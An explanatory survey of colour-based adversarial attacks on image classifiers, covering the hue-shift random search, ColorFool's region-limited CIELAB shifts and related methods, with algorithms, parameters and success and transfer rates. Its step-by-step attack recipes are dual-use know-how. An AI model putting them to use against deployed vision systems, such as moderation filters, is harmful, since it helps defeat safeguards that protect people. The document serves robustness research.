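# Colour-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers: hue shifts, region-based recolouring and colourisation networks

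## Recolouring as an attack, and the colour spaces it uses

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "golf cart" or "umbrella". An adversarial example is an image altered so that the classifier gets the label wrong while people still recognise the original object. A colour-based attack makes such images by changing colours, often by a lot. For example, it might turn a grey wall green or a blue car orange while leaving every outline in place. Since 2018, researchers have published a series of these attacks, which differ mainly in their methods for choosing the new colours.

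### Norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks

Most research on adversarial examples deals with changes too small to notice. Write $x$ for the image, $F(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives it, and $\delta$ for the change to the pixels. The attacker wants the smallest change that flips the label:

$$\min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x).$$

In practice attackers often fix a budget $\epsilon$ and accept any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. This is a norm-bounded attack, a norm being a measure of the size of $\delta$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and the $L_0$ norm counts how many values changed. The usual $L_\infty$ budget, according to Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255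 scale of an ordinary image file. A standard attack of this type, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's error on the original label $y$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the clipping pulls the image back inside the budget. Every pixel gets its own nudge, so the result is the old picture plus faint, fine-grained noise.

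The budget is a poor proxy for whether people can see the difference. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, point out that rotating a picture slightly produces a large norm although people hardly notice the change. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, note that an image with a small norm can still look unnatural. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, argue that in real use people see an adversarial image without the original next to it, so the image only has to avoid suspicion. That is a much weaker requirement than looking the same as the original.

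Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, wrote the problem down with no budget at all. With $\Omega$ for the human visual system, the task is to

$$\text{find } x^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \ \text{ and } \ F(x^*) \neq F(x).$$

The attacker looks for an image that people label as before but the model labels differently. The formula does not limit the size of the change, and attacks of this kind are called unrestricted. $\Omega$ depends on human vision, which no attacker can run inside a search loop, so each attack substitutes a rule such as "keep the brightness" or "leave people's skin alone". One call to the classifier shows whether the model's label has changed, but it remains an assumption that people would still give the original label until somebody shows them the images.

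The formula also compares the new label with the model's old label, which may itself have been wrong. Hosseini and Poovendran count a clean image that the model already misclassifies as an adversarial example with zero perturbation. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing unrestricted attacks with human raters, requires the model to have labelled the original correctly, because otherwise an attacker could claim success by doing nothing.

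An attack's success rate, the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, is hard to interpret if it includes images the model already got wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the models misclassified between 5.8% and 19.2% of untouched images. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, attacked only images that the model had classified correctly. A success rate of 20% would therefore be a real effect in their study but close to nothing on the worst model in Yuan and colleagues' comparison.

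### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, so they can compute gradients, which show which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label counts as success.

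An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker did not use to make it. An attacker can therefore attack a closed system without querying it first, by making an image that fools a substitute model and then submitting that image. Yuan and colleagues call this a "black-box" attack. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) uses the same term for a different and often easier setting, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the target and sees its outputs.

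Norm-bounded adversarial images tend to transfer poorly to other networks. In *A Differentiable Color Filter for Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran BIM with a budget of 8/255 against Inception-V3 and fooled it every time. The same attack fooled VGG-16 on 16.24% of 505 images that both networks had originally labelled the same way.

### HSV and CIELAB

Image files store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Laidlaw and Feizi point out that distances between RGB colours match perceived differences only weakly, and that no RGB channel separates brightness from colour. An attacker who wants to change an image's colours but not its shapes therefore usually converts it to another colour space first.

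HSV stands for hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, scaled from 0 to 1, and runs from red through orange, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red, so that 1 and 0 are the same hue. Saturation is colourfulness, with 0 giving grey. Value is simply the largest of the three RGB components:

$$V = \max(R, G, B), \qquad S = \frac{V - \min(R, G, B)}{V}.$$

Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-shift attack changes an image's hue and saturation but leaves its value fixed, which they treat as the channel that carries an object's structure.

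The value channel $V$ in HSV only roughly matches perceived brightness. Pure yellow (1, 1, 0), pure blue (0, 0, 1) and white (1, 1, 1) all have a value of 1, so yellow lettering on a white sign has no outline in the value channel. Adding 0.5 to the hue turns the yellow into blue and leaves $V$ unchanged, but the lettering looks far darker.

CIELAB (Lab) comes closer to what people perceive. Its L channel is lightness, from black at 0 to white at 100. The a channel runs from green to red and the b channel from blue to yellow. Both range from −128 to +127 in the version described in *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks. The space is designed so that colours an equal distance apart look roughly equally different. The pure yellow above has a lightness of about 97 and the pure blue about 32, although HSV gives both the same value (V).

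Two of the attacks hold L fixed. ColorFool, by Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, shifts only a and b. cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, passes L to a network that others had trained to colour black-and-white photographs, and uses the a and b values it outputs. A black-and-white print of the picture would look the same before and after either attack, apart from rounding and clipping in the conversion back to RGB.

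The remaining attacks can also change brightness. Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColorAdv works best in CIELUV, a relative of CIELAB whose colour channels are called U and V (this V is not the value channel in HSV). It allows L to change by up to 6 units. The Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF), from Zhao and colleagues, adjusts the red, green and blue channels, each with its own curve. Natural Color Fool (NCF), from Yuan and colleagues, uses CIELAB but multiplies each pixel's three values by a 3×3 matrix, which mixes L with a and b.

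These attacks protect shape by another route. Laidlaw and Feizi set it out as a contrast between two kinds of change:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \to (x_1+\delta_1, \dots, x_n+\delta_n) \quad \text{against} \quad (x_1, \dots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

On the left, every pixel gets its own change, while on the right a single function $f$ recolours the whole image, so pixels that had the same colour still match afterwards. If $f$ is also smooth, similar colours stay similar, which preserves the shading on curved surfaces. The hue shift uses a single function in this way and also keeps the value channel fixed. ColorFool and cAdv can map the same grey to different colours in different parts of the image, so they rely more on the fixed L channel.

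Only the oldest of these attacks, by Hosseini and Poovendran, uses HSV, partly because this colour space is awkward for methods that follow gradients. Laidlaw and Feizi tried it and found that the derivative of the conversion from RGB is highly discontinuous. This doesn't affect Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, which uses random search and needs no derivative.

### Why colour

Hosseini and Poovendran chose colour because of the shape bias, people's tendency to go mainly by shape when they name an unfamiliar object. They cite a 1988 study of early word learning by Landau, Smith and Jones, writing in their introduction that shape outweighs size and texture, and in their method section that it outweighs colour. Extending the finding to colour looks like an extrapolation, though a mild one, since a purple car is still plainly a car. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*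 (2023) gives the same rationale for colour-space attacks in general, that people classify objects by geometry rather than colour.

The rationale fails when colour helps define an object. A lime shifted to yellow is arguably a lemon, in which case the model's new label is not a mistake.

Classifiers use colour. When Aydin and colleagues fed greyscale copies to their networks, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and from 92.6% to 79.5% on a set of larger photographs. A plain tint lowers accuracy more. *Adversarial Color Film* (2022), which describes a physical attack using coloured film, includes a test on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. A simulated magenta film, applied identically to every picture with no search for the network's weaknesses, cut the accuracy of a ResNet50 network by more than a third, to 49.27%.

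Another reason to work in the colour channels is that people notice distortions of brightness more readily than distortions of colour, which is why image compression discards more of the colour. Aydin and colleagues tested this with an older attack that displaces pixels slightly and their own version, which displaces only the colour channels. They showed 77 participants ten originals, each beside an altered or identical copy. Participants judged the colour-only version to be the same as the original in 77.53% of cases, compared with 50.51% for the older attack and 87.01% for identical copies. The displacements were small, so the result is weak evidence about images in which every hue has changed.

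In Laidlaw and Feizi's experience, by contrast, changes in lightness are usually *less* noticeable than changes in colour. The two findings are probably compatible, because the attacks differ. Aydin and colleagues changed pixels locally, which distorts edges if the brightness changes too. Laidlaw and Feizi apply one function to the whole image, and an evenly darker photograph looks like one taken with a shorter exposure. If this explanation is right, keeping the brightness channel fixed matters most for attacks that treat neighbouring pixels differently.

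Defences such as JPEG compression and median filtering can remove much of the noise from a norm-bounded attack, because that noise varies from one pixel to the next (it has a high spatial frequency). Recolouring changes broad areas together, at low frequency, so a filter that smooths over neighbouring pixels has little effect on it. Bhattad and colleagues observed such smooth changes in cAdv's images and explained that colours are usually even within an object's boundaries. Hosseini and Poovendran note that changing each pixel's hue and saturation independently produces visible noise, so they shift all pixels by the same amount.

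The changes are large when measured by traditional $L_p$ distances. In the preprint that introduced the colour filter, Zhao and colleagues measured an $L_2$ distance of 6.64 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.0314 for BIM at a budget of 8/255. One intermediate setting of their filter gave distances of 40.61 and 0.1803, both about six times as large.

### Dates and names

| Attack | First appeared | Source | Colour space | Brightness channel held fixed | Other names |
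|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 2018 | Hosseini and Poovendran | HSV | V | SemanticAdv, SemAdv, SAE, SA |
| cAdv | April 2019 | Bhattad and colleagues | CIELAB | L | BigAdv |
| ReColorAdv | 2019 | Laidlaw and Feizi | CIELUV or RGB | none | |
| ColorFool | November 2019 | Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues | CIELAB | L | |
| AdvCF | February 2020 | Zhao and colleagues | RGB | none | ACE |
| NCF | October 2022 | Yuan and colleagues | CIELAB | none | |

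The attacks did not grow steadily more elaborate. cAdv, the second oldest, needs a colourisation network trained on a large collection of photographs. Seven months later, ColorFool returned to random guessing, using a map of the image's regions to limit the guesses, and the filter of 2020 needs only gradients and a set of curve parameters. NCF, the newest, is also the most elaborate, and needs a segmentation model, a library of colours and a substitute classifier.

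The name "SemanticAdv" refers to two unrelated attacks. In the ColorFool paper it means the hue shift. Elsewhere it usually means the attack in *SemanticAdv* (2019) by Qiu and colleagues, which edits facial attributes, such as how far the mouth is open, and which they tried on a real face-verification service. Yuan and colleagues use the name for Qiu's attack and call the hue shift SAE or SA. The name "BigAdv" comes from cAdv's first title, *Big but Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations via Semantic Manipulation*.

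The February 2020 preprint introduced AdvCF as Adversarial Color Filtering, the conference version renamed it Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE), and the longer paper that followed went back to AdvCF. Yuan and colleagues compare their attack with "ACE", which is the same method. The coloured-film attack, also called AdvCF, is unrelated.

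## Random search over hue and saturation

In Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-shift attack, the attacker draws two random numbers, uses them to shift the hue and saturation of the whole image, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats until the label changes. The attacker needs only the predicted label, not gradients or confidence scores.

The method's stand-in for human vision is a rule that the value channel must stay as it was:

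$$\text{find } x^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^*_V = x_V \ \text{ and } \ F(x^*) \neq F(x).$$

The attack applies the same hue and saturation shifts to every pixel to avoid coloured noise. This also cuts the number of unknowns in a 32×32 image from 2,048 to two.

### The algorithm

The inputs are a classifier $F$, an image $x$ and a maximum number of trials $N$, which Hosseini and Poovendran set to 1,000. The attacker converts $x$ to HSV and then runs these steps for $i = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$, where $U(a,b)$ means that every number between $a$ and $b$ is equally likely:

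1. Draw one hue shift for the whole image, $\delta_H \sim U(0, 1)$.
2. Draw one saturation shift for the whole image, $\delta_S \sim U(-i/N,\ i/N)$.
3. Turn every pixel's hue: $x^*_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1$.
4. Shift every pixel's saturation: $x^*_S = \text{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\ 0,\ 1)$.
5. Keep the value channel, $x^*_V = x_V$, and give the result to the classifier. If $F(x^*) \neq F(x)$, return $x^*$ and stop.

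If all $N$ trials fail, the algorithm returns nothing.

Steps 3 and 4 treat overflow differently because hue is circular, while saturation has a minimum and a maximum. A hue of 0.9 shifted by 0.3 wraps from 1.2 to 0.2, so a pink becomes a yellowish green. The algorithm instead cuts saturation off at 0 or 1, because wrapping would turn a very vivid colour grey.

Hosseini and Poovendran widen the saturation interval with each trial because they want the smallest shift that fools the classifier. A large negative shift leaves the picture nearly grey, and a large positive one makes it lurid. On the first trial $i = 0$, so only the hue changes. By the 101st trial the saturation can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, and by the last trial it can move by up to 0.999, almost the full scale.

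This only approximates the minimum, because the algorithm returns the first image that works and a later draw might have worked with a smaller $\delta_S$. Still, an image that fools the classifier early keeps roughly its original colourfulness, while one that takes many draws may come out washed out or garish.

The search does not protect hue in this way. Every angle is equally likely on every trial, so five draws in six turn the colours by more than 30 degrees, the distance from red to orange (own arithmetic). A smaller turn is sometimes enough. An independent code repository named after Hosseini and Poovendran's paper includes a picture of a ship that a classifier labelled a frog after a hue turn of 0.193 radians, about 11 degrees. The original algorithm does not favour a small turn like this over one of 180 degrees.

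### How often it works

Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a standard convolutional network. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% on the ordinary test images to 5.7% on the attacked ones. The attack succeeded on about 94% of the images the network had originally classified correctly (own arithmetic). A network trained to resist norm-bounded attacks was only slightly more accurate on attacked images, but one trained on recoloured images was much more accurate.

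The first trial, a single random hue shift, fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of the images. The network still classifies most images correctly after one random recolouring, but its accuracy falls to 5.7% because the attacker gets up to 1,000 attempts per image and needs only one success. If 1% of the possible shifts fool the network on a given image, and that share stays the same throughout the search, a single draw has a 99% chance of missing, but the chance that 1,000 draws all miss is about 0.004% (own arithmetic). The 5.7% is therefore a worst-case figure and a poor guide to how VGG16 would perform on photographs with an accidental colour cast.

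Hosseini and Poovendran compare their recoloured images with photographic negatives, which networks also misclassify. An attacker can try many shifts in hue and saturation, but an image has only one negative, so the attacker has nothing left to adjust if the classifier gets it right. People also find negatives harder to recognise than recoloured images.

The attack also works against other networks and on larger images. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues re-implemented it for their comparison with ColorFool, and counted it as successful whenever it changed the label the network gave the clean image. Its success rate against ResNet-50, a deeper network than VGG16, was 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and 88.9% on ImageNet. Its success rate against AlexNet, an older and weaker network, was above 99% on both datasets.

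Their formula for the attack differs slightly from the original, however. It draws both shifts from the interval between 0 and 1, so saturation can only rise, and by half the full scale on average from the first trial onwards. If their code follows the formula, it produces gaudier images than Hosseini and Poovendran's algorithm would, which would affect any comparison of naturalness that relies on their version.

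### Hue or saturation?

The share of the damage caused by hue is harder to determine. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random draws with gradient steps. Its attack starts from a random hue shift and takes up to ten steps in whichever direction increases the classifier's error, and it can reach any shift on the hue circle. This reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.1% to 50.9%, or to 45.8% when the attack could also multiply the saturation by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

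Those are success rates of roughly 33% and 40% on images the network originally classified correctly (own arithmetic), far below the 88.9% from random search. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10. The repository named after Hosseini and Poovendran's paper lists Hsiung and colleagues' accuracy figures for a ResNet-50 on that dataset as 95.2% on clean images, 81.8% under the hue attack and 94.0% under the saturation attack. Its own re-run gave similar results of 92.72% on clean images and 81.65% under the hue attack. A gradient search over the whole hue circle thus fooled ResNet-50 about as often as a single random shift fooled VGG16.

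One possible explanation is that many of the random search's successes come from extreme saturation. Late trials can remove nearly all the colour or push every colour close to its maximum, while a saturation factor between 0.7 and 1.3 can do neither. Another is that the gradient search misses hues that would have fooled the classifier. Hsiung and colleagues describe the error as a highly non-convex function of their attack's parameters, so it can have many separate peaks. Their step-size formula makes each step at least 45 degrees of hue (own arithmetic), so ten steps can jump over a narrow peak. Hundreds of random draws cover the hue circle much more finely.

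Both explanations are plausible, and differences between the networks may also matter. Running the original search with saturation fixed would help distinguish the explanations, but Hosseini and Poovendran report a hue-only figure for the first trial only.

### Aiming for a particular label

The attack is much weaker when the attacker wants one specific wrong label. On CIFAR-10 images that VGG16 had classified correctly, Hosseini and Poovendran's targeted version succeeded in 35.4% of cases. Each image has nine wrong classes, so the attack succeeded for about three of them on average.

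While developing cAdv, Bhattad and colleagues tried the targeted version against ResNet-50 on ImageNet images from ten clearly different classes, and it succeeded 1.20% of the time. They conclude that the method doesn't scale to complex datasets. That is fair for targeted attacks but too strong as a general claim, because Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues later measured 88.9% untargeted success on ImageNet against the same type of network.

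The number of classes explains much of the difference. A misclassified CIFAR-10 image must receive one of nine wrong labels, so even a random search will often produce the target label. An ImageNet classifier has 999 possible wrong labels. In most of Bhattad and colleagues' published examples, the target is another of the same ten classes. If that was also true in this test, the attack reached an average of about 0.11 of the nine possible targets per image, compared with 3.2 on CIFAR-10 (own arithmetic).

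### What two parameters can reach

A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, but the hue shift can move it only along a two-dimensional surface. One dimension loops round the colour wheel, and the other runs from grey to full saturation. A thousand random draws cover this surface fairly well, about as densely as a grid with 32 steps in each direction (own arithmetic). An untargeted attack will therefore probably succeed if the classifier gives a different label on any sizeable patch of the surface. A targeted attack needs one particular label, and if that label doesn't appear on the surface, more trials won't help.

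Shifting hue and saturation across a whole image can't produce many of the changes a person could make in a photo editor. The hue shift can't recolour the background without recolouring the object. It also keeps the angles between hues fixed, so a red ball and green grass, which are a third of the colour wheel apart, stay that far apart.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, use a more flexible colour transformation, with twelve parameters for the whole image. They multiply each pixel's red, green and blue values by a 3×3 matrix and add a constant to each channel. They describe the resulting search space as sparser but broader than that of a norm-bounded attack. It includes images far from the original but excludes most of those close to it.

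Chen and colleagues used gradients to find targeted adversarial images on CIFAR-10, even with a single matrix for the whole picture, although some of the images were of poor quality. They then grouped the pixels by colour and gave each group its own matrix. They measured quality with the Structural Similarity Index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

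| Colour groups | Parameters | Mean SSIM, CIFAR-10 | Mean SSIM, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole image) | 12 | 0.848 | 0.635 |
| 8 | 96 | 0.934 | 0.838 |
| 16 | 192 | 0.941 | 0.842 |

Most of the gain came with the first eight groups. With one group per pixel, the method would become an ordinary pixel-by-pixel attack. The house numbers, cropped from street photographs, needed larger changes than the CIFAR-10 images, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because the house numbers have fewer colours and simpler shapes. Both networks were small, and the one for CIFAR-10 was only 78% accurate, so a stronger network might be harder to fool.

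Random search scales poorly as the number of dimensions grows. In twelve dimensions, 1,000 random draws are equivalent to a grid with fewer than two points along each dimension (own arithmetic). An attacker searching that many dimensions needs gradients, a more efficient search or some prior idea of which colours to try.

### Where the odd colours come from

The attack rotates the hue of every pixel by the same angle, whatever object the pixel belongs to. A 120° rotation is easy to calculate because it moves each pixel's red value to green, its green to blue and its blue to red. The table shows the effect of 120° and 180° rotations on three made-up but typical colours, with saturation unchanged (own arithmetic).

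| | Original (R, G, B) | After a third of a turn | After half a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | (0.9, 0.7, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.9, 0.7), mint green | (0.6, 0.8, 0.9), pale blue |
| Grass | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), dark blue | (0.4, 0.2, 0.5), purple |
| Sky | (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.5, 0.7), pink | (0.9, 0.7, 0.5), tan |

A pink or tan sky could pass for a sunset, but not above blue or purple grass and a person with green or blue skin. Few hue rotations, apart from small ones, keep sky, grass and skin plausible at the same time. A picture of a car in an empty car park may still look natural after a large rotation, because cars come in many colours and tarmac has little hue to change.

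Bhattad and colleagues call the attack's images unrealistic, while Hosseini and Poovendran say that the original object is recognisable in all of their images. Both can be right, because a green face is still recognisably a face. Hosseini and Poovendran's formal definition requires only that people give the altered image the same label as the original. Their description of the images as natural-looking is harder to defend.

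### Brightness changes too

Holding $V$ fixed doesn't hold perceived brightness fixed, as the half turn from pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), to pure blue, (0, 0, 1), shows. Relative luminance, which weights the light in each channel by the eye's sensitivity to it, measures the change. With the standard weights for computer displays, and $R$, $G$ and $B$ as linear amounts of light, it is

$$Y = 0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B,$$

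which gives about 0.93 for the yellow and 0.07 for the blue (own arithmetic). The surface has become roughly thirteen times darker, although the attack's only constraint on brightness was satisfied exactly. Black lettering on a yellow taxi would stay black and become hard to read.

The luminance of paler colours changes less, but still substantially. A yellow at half saturation, (1, 1, 0.5), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1), and its luminance falls from about 0.94 to 0.27 (own arithmetic, after converting the stored values to linear light).

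A greyscale copy of the picture would therefore look different after the attack, with some areas darker and others lighter. Part of the attack's success may come from these changes in light and dark rather than from colour, and the published accuracy figures don't measure the two effects separately.

### What clipping does to saturation

Clipping can erase detail that was visible only as a difference in saturation. Suppose a red apple, (1, 0.2, 0.2), has a pale highlight, (1, 0.5, 0.5). Their saturations are 0.8 and 0.5, and both have a value of 1. Raising the saturation by 0.5 clips both saturations to 1, so both colours become (1, 0, 0) before the hue shift and the highlight disappears. Lowering it by 0.5 turns the highlight white and the rest of the apple pale pink.

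When $\delta_S$ is close to its minimum of $-1$, the whole picture becomes a grey copy of its value channel. Yellow lettering on a white sign would vanish because it has no outline in that channel, even though the attack keeps $V$ fixed to preserve shapes.

Adding to the saturation also tints greys and whites. They have no hue, but software usually stores their hue as 0, the same as red. A saturation shift of 0.3 and a hue shift of a third of a turn therefore change white to (0.7, 1, 0.7), a light green, and give every neutral grey in the picture the same tint.

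Real grey surfaces are worse, because camera noise makes their pixels slightly coloured. Two neighbouring pixels on a grey wall might be (0.50, 0.50, 0.49), which is faintly yellow, and (0.49, 0.50, 0.50), which is faintly cyan. Each has a saturation of 0.02, and nobody would notice the difference. Adding 0.4 to the saturation turns them into (0.50, 0.50, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.50, 0.50), even with no change in hue (own arithmetic). The wall now has visible coloured speckles, the kind of noise that a uniform shift was supposed to prevent.

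Hsiung and colleagues multiply the saturation, which largely avoids both problems. A pure grey stays grey whatever the factor, and even at their upper limit of 1.3, the wall's saturation would rise only from 0.02 to 0.026.

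## ColorFool: colour limits set by image region

Like the hue-shift attack, ColorFool tries random colour changes, but it first divides the image into regions, so that a person's skin can keep its colour while the wall behind turns purple. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues observed that people expect some things to have a narrow range of colours but accept almost any colour on others, such as walls and curtains. They chose four categories in which unusual colours would catch a viewer's eye: people, vegetation, water and sky.

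As with the hue shift, the attacker needs to see only the classifier's predicted label. ColorFool also uses a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a type of object. The attacker runs this network on their own computer, so it requires no further access to the classifier.

### The algorithm

1. Segment the image. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues use a network trained on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scene photographs, which distinguishes 150 types of region. Each region has a binary mask, so a pixel is either in it or out of it.
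2. Separate people, vegetation (such as grass and trees), water (such as seas, rivers and swimming pools) and sky from everything else.
3. Convert the image to CIELAB.
4. Draw random shifts for the a and b channels. People get no shift, the other three categories get shifts from "natural-colour" ranges, and all remaining regions get shifts from the full range.
5. On trial $n$ of at most $N$, multiply the shifts by $n/N$ and add them to the pixels. For a pixel in region $k$,

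$$(L,\ a,\ b) \to \Big(L,\ a + \tfrac{n}{N}\,\delta^a_k,\ b + \tfrac{n}{N}\,\delta^b_k\Big).$$

6. Join the regions, convert the picture back to RGB and query the classifier. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise start the next trial with new random shifts.

The factor $n/N$ gradually widens the range of all colour changes, as Hosseini and Poovendran's interval did for saturation alone. ColorFool starts with changes too small to see and increases them, so an image that is easy to get misclassified stays close to its original colours. This gradual increase takes extra queries. With $N = 1{,}000$, an unprotected region can move by at most 1.3 units in either channel on the tenth trial (own arithmetic), so the first few trials achieve almost nothing.

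ColorFool works at the photograph's original resolution and returns an image of the same size. This matters to people who want to post the picture afterwards, which was one of the intended uses. One of the test sets covered 60 privacy-sensitive types of scene chosen for Pixel Privacy, a 2018 research challenge.

### The colour ranges

For each sensitive region, let $l$ be the lowest value in a channel and $u$ the highest. The allowed shifts, before scaling by $n/N$, are:

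| Region | Shift in a | Shift in b |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetation | $-128 - l^a$ to $-u^a$ | $-l^b$ to $127 - u^b$ |
| Water and sky | $-128 - l^a$ to $-u^a$ | $-128 - l^b$ to $-u^b$ |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 |

If a lawn's *a* values run from −40 to −10, the lowest allowed shift is −128 + 40 = −88, which moves them to between −128 and −98, the far green end of the scale. The highest is +10, which moves them to between −30 and 0, so no pixel crosses to the red side. The rule for *b* likewise keeps vegetation on the yellow side. If the lawn's *b* values run from 15 to 45, the shift can be anything from −15 to 82. Together, the two rules let grass turn lime green or straw yellow but not purple.

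Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues base the ranges on the colours people recommend for objects in greyscale pictures, which colourisation research also uses. The rules are cruder than this basis suggests, since they divide the plane of a and b into quarters and assign vegetation to the green-yellow quarter, and water and sky to the green-blue one. If a region's colour is already in its assigned quarter, a shift of zero is allowed and the scaled shifts keep it there. If it starts outside, its colour has to shift.

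A red sunset starts outside the range of colours that ColorFool allows for sky. Suppose the sky's a values run from 15 to 45 and its b values from 20 to 55, a range of pinks and oranges. The sky rule then allows a shift in a of −143 to −45 and a shift in b of −148 to −55 (own derivation, like the rest of this example). Neither range includes zero, and even the smallest full-strength shift turns the most vivid orange grey and the palest parts blue. Larger shifts go further. Early trials scale the shift down, so a sunset that fools the classifier at once only looks a little faded. About a third of the way through the trials, an average draw cancels the red and yellow in the middle of the range, and later draws turn the sky blue. Autumn leaves have the same problem because the vegetation rule shifts any red foliage towards green.

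Like real sunsets, some blue skies are outside the quarter, because a saturated blue has a positive a value in CIELAB. A deep sky blue with RGB values of (0.25, 0.4, 0.8) has an a of about 20, so at full strength it has to move at least that far towards green. But the rule allows a shift of −60 in a and +20 in b for an ordinary pale blue sky, (0.5, 0.7, 0.9). After clipping, the result is roughly (0, 0.79, 0.75) (own arithmetic), a turquoise that few people have ever seen in the sky.

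Using the extremes $l$ and $u$ also makes the ranges sensitive to stray pixels. If the mask of the lawn above includes a single red flower with an a value of 60, the allowed shift in a narrows from between −88 and 10 to between −88 and −60, and the whole lawn turns vivid green on late trials. If the values in a region span more than 128 units, the lower limit exceeds the upper limit and the formula allows no shift at all.

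### One shift for the remaining regions, or several

It is less clear how ColorFool treats regions outside the four categories. The original formula numbers the shift for each sensitive region but not the shift for the other regions, which implies that the others all share one. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), a later paper from the same group, restates the formula with a separately numbered shift for each of these other regions.

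The two versions would produce different pictures. With a shared shift, a grey wall, car and pavement would all take on the same tint, as if photographed under coloured light. With separate shifts, the wall could turn pink and the car green. Separate shifts would also enlarge the search. A shared shift needs at most eight random numbers per trial, two each for vegetation, water, sky and the rest, if each category forms one region. Giving ten unprotected regions their own shifts would raise that to as many as 26 (own arithmetic), and random search would cover the possible combinations much less thoroughly.

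Both versions shift the colours of water and sky separately, so a lake can turn green under the deep blue sky it should reflect.

### Success and transfer

To measure how much the limits reduce the attack's success, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran ColorFool-r, a variant without special treatment of the four categories. They attacked ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class, then tested the resulting images on two networks the attacker had not used. A change from one wrong label to another counts as a success.

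| Attack on ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50 (attacked) | ResNet-18 (unseen) | AlexNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
| ColorFool-r | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% |
| Hue shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| BIM (norm-bounded) | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |

The regional limits lower ColorFool's success rate on the attacked network by about three percentage points, though on CIFAR-10 the limited version did slightly better, at 97.5% against 95.6%. The limits have little effect because most pictures contain plenty else to recolour, but ColorFool could not change any pixel of a portrait that fills the frame.

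ColorFool beat the hue shift on the attacked network in all nine combinations of dataset and network. But the hue shift transferred better in 17 of the 18 tests on unseen networks, by this report's count. The exception was the transfer from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. All three colour attacks transferred far better than BIM. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that BIM overfits to the parameters of the network it attacks, and that random colour changes avoid this.

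The AlexNet column makes every colour attack look stronger than it is, because AlexNet labelled only 51.7% of the untouched images correctly and its label changes easily. In the opposite direction, from AlexNet to ResNet-50, ColorFool's success rate was 11.4%, compared with 35.9% for the hue shift.

Yuan and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 1,000 photographs with newer networks. They created the altered images by attacking ResNet-18, then tested them on eight other networks. The average success rate was 24.5% for ColorFool and 37.7% for the hue shift. The eight networks misclassified an average of 11.5% of the original photographs (own arithmetic), so ColorFool added 13 percentage points and the hue shift about 26. On one of the eight, the transformer DeiT-S, ColorFool raised the error rate only from 5.8% to 9.2%.

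### Why the hue shift transfers better

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the hue shift's large colour changes across the whole image. These changes affect regions that are more informative for the classifier, but also regions to which human vision is sensitive, so the colours look unnatural. On this account, ColorFool trades some transferability for more natural colours.

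The paper's own results suggest that protecting the four categories is not why ColorFool transfers less well than the hue shift. ColorFool-r protects nothing, yet its 60.8% on AlexNet is less than two points above ColorFool and 16 points below the hue shift.

The size of the changes is a more likely explanation. ColorFool starts with faint changes and stops at the first success, so its images tend to be only just past the point where the attacked network changes its label. Another network may need a larger change. The hue shift makes large changes from the first draw, especially in the re-implementation used for this comparison, which shifts saturation more.

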